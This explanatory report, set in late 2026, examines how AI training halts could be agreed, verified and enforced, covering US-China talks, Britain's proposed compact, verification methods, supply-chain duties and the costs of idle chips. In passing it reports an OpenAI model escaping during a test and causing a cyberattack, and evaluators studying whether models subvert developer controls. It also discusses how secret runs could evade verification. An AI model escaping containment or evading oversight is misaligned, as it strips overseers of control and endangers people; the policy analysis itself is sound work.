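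False alarms could also start a conflict. Suppose each of two rivals has a 5% chance each year of mistaking an ordinary training run for an attempt at dominance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 64%. The two sides have also never agreed on which projects would justify an attack, so a government might start a project without knowing that its rival would consider it grounds for one.

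Sabotage may not stop the project. Model weights are easy to copy, so a developer that loses a data centre can continue from a backup elsewhere. The developer's government might also respond to the attack by moving the work underground and giving it more money.

The precedents mostly involve strong countries attacking weaker ones. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, other countries responded with sanctions, which did not stop it. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be far riskier than any of these cases, and if neither government dared to carry one out, the threat would not deter the other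 for long.

### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. At their September summit they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical.

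Neither statement requires anyone to stop training, limits computation, or sets a condition under which either country would halt a run. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next talks were due around a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that month. Shortly beforehand, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

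The channel could still make a later halt easier. If an American model escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, officials could tell Beijing that the resulting cyberattack was an accident and warn Chinese developers to look for the same fault. Secure channels belong to the second of the stages that Scher and colleagues describe, although the two countries have skipped most of the joint promises in the first.

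A communication channel between governments works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A more hopeful example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty that banned most kinds of nuclear test. The hotline showed that the two governments could reach a small agreement while they were still arguing about a large one, though it did not cause the treaty.

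### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and it wants the group's members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

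The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

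The proposed compact doesn't require anyone to stop training either. Its first aim comes closest, since stepping in could mean shutting down a model or a training run, but the proposal doesn't specify who would have to do this or when. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. They could set a danger level at which developers must stop.

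The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either the United States or China could block a duty to stop, or accept it and later ignore it. Britain would have to turn the compact into a treaty, or persuade governments to write its standards into their own laws, before any developer was obliged to halt a run.

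## How could anyone check that training had stopped?

The chips that train a model can also run an existing one for customers or test it for dangerous behaviour. An operator switches between these jobs by starting a different program, so a busy data centre does not show whether a developer is obeying a halt.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell apart from inference, because the model spends much of a training run attempting tasks, which is inference. A large part of the run can therefore look like ordinary use from outside.

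A verifier therefore has to find out what the known chips are doing and whether anyone is training on undeclared chips. Eight methods could help, listed roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What can it detect? | Who must consent? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | What the company admits | The company | In use |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden work that an insider knows about | Only the insider | In use within countries, proposed for treaties |
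| Embedded evaluators | Training inside one company | The company, unless a law compels it | In trial |
| Cloud providers' records | Large rentals of chips, and who paid | The provider, unless a law or court compels it | Kept for billing; proposed for checking a halt |
| Chip registers and site inspections | Missing or undeclared chips | Owners and their governments | Proposed |
| Power and satellite observation | Large sites and big changes in their power use | Nobody for satellites; the owner or utility for meter readings | Satellites in use for mapping sites, metering proposed |
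| Network monitoring | Traffic typical of a large training run | The data centre's owner | Proposed |
| Features built into chips | A chip's location or workload | Chip makers, owners and usually governments | Optional location software exists; the rest is proposed |

### Company statements and whistleblowers

A company chooses what to disclose in its statements, but a false statement carries some legal risk. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Investors could also sue Anthropic, now a listed company, if it misled them about a halt.

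Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests having five or more employees from different divisions sign a company's statement that it has stopped training, to make the statement more reliable. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher considers requiring the employees' signatures cheap but useless against a highly competent cheat.

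Whistleblowers can expose a run that outsiders don't know exists. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, along with anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%, but if only 20 know, it is 18%. As AI agents take over more of the work of training, fewer people will need to know.

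### What can embedded evaluators see?

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also supports them, noting that outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release, too late to have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

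Companies gave outsiders more access during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic.

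Access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data allowed METR to challenge the company's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The public could check little about whether training had stopped. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to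 publish, and outsiders would need that information to confirm a halt themselves.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model and monitoring records.
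- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developer's controls.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

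Critics told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

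Mowshowitz quotes one of Apollo's terms, which bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentioned a hidden training run during a halt, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

None of these evaluators has the job of confirming a halt. METR's access to one large run at OpenAI would not reveal a second run on another cluster. To confirm that all training had stopped, an evaluator would need a list of every chip the company owns or rents, and the records from the software that assigns jobs to them. If 100,000 chips were available for a week, those records should account for 16.8 million chip-hours, including idle time, and a large unexplained gap would justify a closer look.

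Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A company planning to resume training in secret could remove its evaluators first, although their removal would alert everyone else. A law could prevent companies from removing evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and the plants' owners cannot remove them.

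Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification before there is much science to support it, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might seize control. This is a bigger obstacle to verifying that the conditions for restarting have been met than to verifying a halt, because an evaluator can tell from job records that a run has stopped without knowing whether the model is safe.

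### Cloud records, chip registers and inspections

Cloud providers know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could aid cyberattacks, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Billing records could reveal a large rental within days, but they don't cover training on a developer's own chips or show what a customer's program does.

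A chip register would cover both rented and privately owned chips. Manufacturers would record each advanced chip's serial number and buyer, owners would report any move, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were missing, a sample of 150 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Even a shortfall this small matters, because in about two weeks those 2,000 chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

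The register would miss chips that entered circulation before it began, including those smuggled into China. It also wouldn't show what the chips are being used for, so inspectors would have to read job records, or rerun randomly chosen pieces of declared work on chips they trust and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how to extend such checks from training to large-scale inference.

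In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections can often replace them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows members to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

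### Power, satellites and network traffic

Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's consent. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track large sites and estimate their capacity. A cluster like the one in the earlier example draws about 150 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is easy to see from above. Sixteen H100s, the treaty draft's limit for an undeclared cluster, draw only about 20 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary office building.

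Power meters give more detail. The power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand over the day, whereas a pretraining run keeps its chips busy around the clock. But companies also run large batches of ordinary work overnight, so a steady load is a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. A drop in power use doesn't prove compliance either, since the work may have moved elsewhere.

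Network traffic is more revealing, because chips training one large model have to exchange results continually across the whole cluster, while chips serving customers can work in small groups, each running its own copy of the model. Inspectors could measure this traffic, or limit the connections between groups so that a large run becomes impractical. Both would be harder with reinforcement learning, where many of the chips are doing inference anyway, and with training methods designed to need little communication.

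These outside measurements are most useful when a halt covers all training. Nobody could have used a power meter to check OpenAI's partial halt of August 2026, because whether a run was covered depended on which model was being trained and how much computation the run would use.

### Features built into chips

Chip makers could build verification into the hardware. A chip might report its location, record how much computation it performs, or stop working unless an authority renews its licence. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach a server. No chip in wide use lets an outsider verify that it isn't training a model.

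New features would also not cover the millions of chips already in use. Owners might try to disable the features, and Scher notes that the closest precedent, the digital locks on films and software, has a poor record. Foreign governments may suspect that the features hide a way to spy on them or switch off their computers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having built.

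### Matching the measures to what a halt restricts

Governments may need to restrict more than one stage of AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between restrictions on training, on post-training, when a developer modifies an existing model, and on inference. It also rates the readiness of each measure as "high" if no technological hurdles remain, "medium" if it needs significant work, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype or important parts are still undefined.

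| What governments restrict | Measure | How would it help? | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Compute thresholds | They define which runs are too large | High |
| Training | Inference-only chips | The chips run models but can't train them efficiently | Medium |
| Inference | Models tied to particular hardware | Thieves can't easily run stolen weights on other chips | Low |
| Post-training | Models that resist further training | Nobody can easily unlock new dangerous abilities | Low |

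Other measures support all three restrictions, because officials have to find chips before they can inspect them or shut them down. Barnett and colleagues give high grades to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers. In-house auditors get a medium grade, and hardware that reports a chip's location or use gets a low one. The grades reflect technical feasibility, not political feasibility. Inspectors already have the technical means to inspect a Chinese data centre, for example, but would need China's permission to enter.

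If a dangerous model already exists, inspectors may need to know what it is working on as well as how large a run is.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a halt on making new AI chips, which would be much easier to verify. Chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that one had closed. Such a halt would not stop anyone from training on existing chips. The whole scheme is a starting point, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes its ideas as "relatively nascent".

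### Checking that researchers have stopped

Better algorithms can undermine a halt on large training runs, so Scher asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher does not settle which kinds they should ban.

Small experiments are the main difficulty. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers created around half of the methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. That is a tenth of the computation that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow without approval, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on a bigger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to find.

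Scher describes 28 possible measures. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best sources on secret projects. In companies that have declared their work, an AI system could scan all the code and alert inspectors only when it found something that looked like banned research. Inspectors could also check runs on registered clusters for new training methods, so that someone who had made a discovery in secret could not use it on the largest clusters without revealing it.

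Other measures focus on people. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they can interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or search offices with a warrant from an international judge. Scher also includes lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. The number of people to monitor is fairly small, perhaps tens of thousands. Most would probably obey a criminal ban, and he guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

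AI systems that do research would change the problem of verification. People object less to monitoring a program than to monitoring a person, but a program is easy to copy and much harder to find. A secret data centre could run AI researchers and test their ideas. Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem for verification and is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify.

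### Trade secrets, surveillance and state secrets

Companies fear that inspectors will leak their methods to competitors or give thieves another way into their systems. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May, others tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

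Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. They could also publish only a confirmation that no covered run took place, whereas a report on how fast a company's models are improving needs detailed evidence to persuade anyone. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, so at least one other independent body should see the full evidence.

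Surveillance is a harder objection to answer, especially when the checks cover researchers. Software that reads their code and messages could help a government find dissidents or suppress legitimate science. Scher suggests automated checks that pass material to a person only when they find a likely breach, and warrants from a judge the host country has accepted. He still warns that bad actors could misuse some of the measures. A halt limited to large training runs would avoid much of this danger, because inspectors could concentrate on data centres.

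Governments will also want to protect secrets at military and intelligence data centres, which use the same kinds of chip, but excluding those sites from inspection would leave an obvious gap. Arms inspectors have dealt with similar problems by limiting what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before a visit, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. AI inspectors could likewise count chips and measure network traffic without reading secret files. A government could still object that even the number of chips reveals too much.

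### How much checking does each kind of halt need?

A voluntary halt needs the least verification because no rival has stopped training on the assumption that the halt is real. If the company only wants time to fix a fault, a public statement and whistleblower protection may be enough. If it wants public credit or hopes that other companies will follow, an evaluator should confirm from job records that the run has stopped and stay at the company until it restarts.

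A coordinated halt between companies requires the same checks at every company, and fast enough detection that no cheat can gain a decisive lead. The example cluster shows how much training could take place between two checks:

- Daily checks: up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- Weekly checks: up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- Checks every 30 days: up to 10^26 FLOP

Weekly checks by a shared evaluator could therefore enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, if the evaluator knows about all the chips. They would be far too infrequent for the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which the cluster reaches in seven hours. That lower limit would require continuous monitoring or a cap on how many chips can work together. Better detection also allows the agreement to work with smaller penalties.

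A coordinated halt between states needs the most verification, because a government might help its own companies hide a violation. Each side would want a chip register, short-notice inspections with equipment it trusts, and its own intelligence on undeclared sites. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed each side to watch the other by satellite and forbidden either to interfere, and an AI treaty could do the same. Using several independent methods would also make detection more likely. If three such methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a secret data centre, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would detect it.

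Officials enforcing a mandatory halt within one country can compel access that a treaty partner would have to negotiate. With the right law, they could demand records from cloud providers, station evaluators in companies and obtain search warrants. They would mostly need legal powers and trained staff rather than new kinds of chip, but their evidence would have to persuade a judge. They would also need some form of chip register, because the law would also cover developers they had never heard of.

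## Who would carry the duty to stop, and who would pay?

The developer's own engineers are usually best placed to stop a training run. They can do so within minutes, and because the training program regularly saves the weights, they can later resume from the last saved copy. But another company often owns the chips, a chip maker sold them, and investors paid for the work. A law or an agreement could give each of these parties duties as well.

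### Along the supply chain

A developer's duty to stop has to cover saved versions and derived models as well as the run that caused the alarm, because stopping one run is quick but finding every copy of a model takes longer. OpenAI ended its faulty test on 20 July 2026 and was still shutting down a related model nine days later.

A data centre owner can act almost as fast, by suspending the developer's account or switching off the power. But it usually can't see what a tenant's programs are doing, so it might cut off service to the developer's customers along with the training run. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the law or endangers the provider's systems. A provider that suspended a developer just because a model seemed worrying could owe damages for breach of contract, and several providers that agreed to do so could face an antitrust suit for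 organising a boycott. A government order would remove most of this legal risk, so cloud companies could do far more in a mandatory halt than in a voluntary or coordinated one.

Some compute providers also compete with the developers who rent from them. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from these rentals, while it also develops its own Grok models. If its customers halted training but kept paying rent, SpaceX would lose nothing and gain time to catch up. If they handed back the chips, SpaceX would lose its largest source of income. A law should therefore specify when a provider must cut off a developer, rather than let the provider decide.

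Chip makers are the slowest to have any effect, because withholding new chips does not stop the use of those already installed. Their most useful duty is to supply records for a chip register before a halt. Nvidia plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China but not which building it was in.

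Such checks would come late for many chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the earlier figure of 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips, that is about a million chips. This matches the top of Scher and colleagues' range for smuggled chips, though the true number may be lower because newer chips use more power.

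Individual researchers can stop a run within minutes if they are on call and have permission to do so. Refusing to work on one is riskier, because most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason. A mandatory halt would reduce that risk in many states. In 1980 the California Supreme Court held that an oil company employee could sue after being fired for refusing to help fix petrol prices illegally. A researcher fired for refusing to work on a banned training run could make the same argument, but not one who refused only because they had signed a pledge to stop.

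A board of directors can order management to stop, but it has to meet first and depends on what managers tell it. Shareholders are even slower, since their main power is to replace directors at a meeting that may be months away.

Governments can stop their own projects faster than anyone else's. Many US federal contracts allow an official to order work stopped for up to 90 days. The contractor must comply at once, and the government normally covers the extra cost. A president can also end a whole programme without a new law, as Richard Nixon did with American biological weapons in November 1969.

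| Actor | Voluntary halt | Coordinated halt | Mandatory halt | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | No duty | Track chips; under a treaty, stop supplying countries outside it | Obey limits on sales and exports | Months |
| Data centre owners and cloud providers | No duty; they can keep charging rent | Share usage records, if their contracts allow it | Refuse covered runs and cut off a developer that disobeys | Minutes to hours after an order |
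| Developers | Keep their own promise | Stop at the agreed trigger and let the others check | Obey the order or face a penalty | Minutes for one job, days for every copy |
| Individual researchers | Follow the employer's decision and report dangers | The same, plus any pledge they have signed | Refuse to do banned work | Minutes for staff on call |
| Investors and boards | Directors decide whether to stop | Directors approve the agreement and its penalties | Directors make sure the company complies | Days for directors, months for shareholders |
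| Governments with their own projects | Stop by their own order | Stop as the treaty requires and admit inspectors | Stop only if the law also covers the state | Hours to days |

### Four hard cases

**Renting chips abroad.** If a Chinese developer rents American chips in Malaysia, an American halt law would not normally bind the developer, but American export controls might bind the chips' owner. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting in third countries, as its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), explained. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres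 count as one, and an owner who later starts renting to such companies also needs a licence.

The rule's limit equals about 760 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is low enough to cover any serious attempt at a frontier run. But data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which is far too long for an emergency. The rule also doesn't depend on how dangerous a run is, and a developer from a country it doesn't list could rent the same chips freely. Malaysia's government would then have to stop the run. An American developer renting there would be easier to stop, because Congress can pass a law that applies to American companies abroad.

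**Building on open weights.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, so the duty to stop falls on whoever trains the model further. They may need so little computation that their own run stays below the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the example cluster could run for 23 hours before reaching that limit, long enough for a great deal of reinforcement learning. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

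American export controls offer little help here. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the export category the Biden administration had created for model weights. That category had never covered weights anyone could download.

A halt might not cover military programmes, because many laws exempt the armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a halt had a similar exemption, a developer could try to continue its run under a defence contract, and the most secretive projects would keep training. Without an exemption, the head of government would have to stop the programme and persuade rivals that it had stopped. Rivals would have reason for doubt. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, then secretly expanded its own programme. Russia's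 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

A small laboratory with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so most proposals would let it keep training. The exemption makes sense while small runs are harmless, because a compliance team costing $2 million a year is a minor expense for a frontier developer but would ruin a laboratory with a budget of $5 million.

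Better algorithms may eventually let a small laboratory build a dangerous model. A duty based on what developers discover would cover that case. Anyone whose model reached a published danger level, in a test or in an incident, would have to stop and report it, however little computation the run had used. Small laboratories rarely have staff who can design such tests, so a government institute would probably have to provide them for free.

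### Can a board stop a profitable training run?

When a listed company voluntarily halts a training run, its directors are spending shareholders' money on safety, which American courts usually allow. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges do not second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict of interest. A board could reasonably decide that a halt would protect the company's value by preventing the theft of its model weights or lawsuits after a break-in.

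An ordinary company's directors can lose that protection if they disregard shareholders' interests altogether. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling shareholders of the classified ads site Craigslist, who had openly adopted a takeover defence to protect the site's public-service culture rather than its value to shareholders. A board that announced it was stopping purely for humanity's sake, whatever the loss to investors, would risk a similar lawsuit.

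Anthropic's directors have more freedom to halt training because the company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and a safety halt fits that purpose well. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can still sue over how directors strike the balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue on that ground, so they cannot use the directors' duty to force a halt.

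OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors face a stricter rule. When it restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

Directors can also be sued for failing to stop. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for neglecting to oversee safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. An AI developer's shareholders could bring a similar claim if its board had no system for learning about escaped models, or ignored repeated warnings. Such claims are hard to win, but they give a cautious board a legal reason to halt.

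A listed company must also avoid misleading investors. If it sells shares while planning a halt that would matter to buyers, it has to disclose the plan. It can't tell some investors before others, which makes it harder to discuss a halt privately with large shareholders.

### How investors reacted to Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's share price rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the 30 November announcement, Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). So investors were not simply punishing the company for caution.

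There is too little evidence to conclude that investors liked the delay itself. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the previous weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. AI shares were also swinging sharply. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index containing many technology companies, had risen 2.6% on the Friday before. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, so nobody could know how much its share price normally moved.

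Anthropic also kept selling its existing products during the delay, and the postponed model would have brought in no revenue for months anyway. A halt that lasted a year or took existing models away from customers would test investors' patience much more.

### What do idle chips cost?

If 100,000 chips stand idle for six weeks, the owner loses 100.8 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 42). The cost depends on the type of chip. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* gives SpaceX's late-November asking prices for newer chips, as reported by SemiAnalysis.

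| Chip | Price per hour | Cost of six idle weeks |
|---|---|---|
| H100, actual deals | $2.74 | $276 million |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $356 million |
| H200, for delivery in early 2027 | About $5 | About $500 million |
| Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation | $10–12 | $1.0–1.2 billion |

The H100 is the closest match to the chip in the earlier examples, so $276 million is the best figure for that cluster. Those examples assumed two dollars an hour, which was too low, and their costs would be 37% higher at the H100 price. Frontier developers often use newer and larger clusters. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for one data centre, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Six weeks of that rent is about $1.7 billion, which a tenant with a fixed contract owes whether or not it trains.

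These sums are the cost only if the chips sit idle. A developer could instead use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, and the cost would then be the value of the lost training minus the value of that other work. Anthropic's delay probably left few chips idle, because its other research continued.

A developer could also rent the chips to someone else. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers have seen AI start-ups quietly trying to do this. SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s at about 23% below the going rate, after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease, apparently for reasons unconnected with the delay. A similar discount would reduce the loss on the H100 cluster to about $64 million. But SpaceX was offering those chips for early 2027, so finding a new tenant can take longer than a six-week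 halt.

If every leading developer stopped training at once and moved its chips to serving customers, the supply of AI answers would jump and their price would drop. Prices had already fallen steeply in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for customers, while chip rents rose, according to Phillips. Customers would benefit, but developers and data centre owners would earn less from each chip. Switching chips off would save little money. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, switching off the 100,000 chips would save about $9 million of electricity over the six weeks.

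Losing ground to rivals could cost a company far more than idle chips. If a company with $50 billion in annual sales fell behind during a halt and lost 5% of those sales for a year, it would lose $2.5 billion, about nine times the cost of the idle H100s. If all its rivals stopped too, this loss might disappear, even though the chips would earn less than if it stopped alone. A coordinated halt is therefore cheaper than a solo one for a company that fears being overtaken, but may be more expensive for one that mostly worries about paying its rent.

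### Who gains and who loses?

A company that halts voluntarily bears most of the cost, which falls on its shareholders and on employees paid partly in shares. Its data centre landlord can still collect rent. The developer just behind the company gains the most commercially, because it gets time to catch up or win over customers. Everyone shares any safety benefit, though most people pay nothing for it.

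A coordinated halt removes that commercial loss but helps the leader stay ahead. A third-place developer that joins gives up its chance to overtake, and a developer that refuses may gain the most. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown is genuine. Whether or not it is, a company that will stop only if its rivals verifiably stop too protects its own position as well as the public.

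The leaders could pay the others to join. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, richer countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs and gave them extra years to comply. Extra years would defeat the purpose of an AI halt, but leading developers could offer those behind them cheap access to existing models, or a share of the revenue from them. Such payments are more realistic in a treaty than between companies, where they would add to the antitrust problem.

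A mandatory halt spreads the cost more widely. Chip makers lose orders, and data centre owners that borrowed to build may struggle to repay their loans. The November export rule gives a rough idea of the scale. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, although the delayed contracts may still go ahead. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost if the government had to compensate owners.

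The effect of a halt on a developer just behind the leaders depends on where officials set the threshold. If only the leader's next run would exceed it, the smaller developer can keep training and catch up. If both developers' next runs would exceed it, the smaller one loses its chance to catch up and may run out of money first, because it earns less from existing models. Any halt that works gives workers whose jobs AI would soon automate more time to prepare, but delays businesses that hope to replace them.

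People waiting for AI's benefits may have the most to lose. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, writes that he went into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. Suppose AI would end a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria. If a halt delayed the cure by a full six weeks, about 69,000 more people would die. If it delayed the cure by only the two to three days that the AI Futures Project estimates for Anthropic's postponement, between 3,300 and 4,900 more would die.

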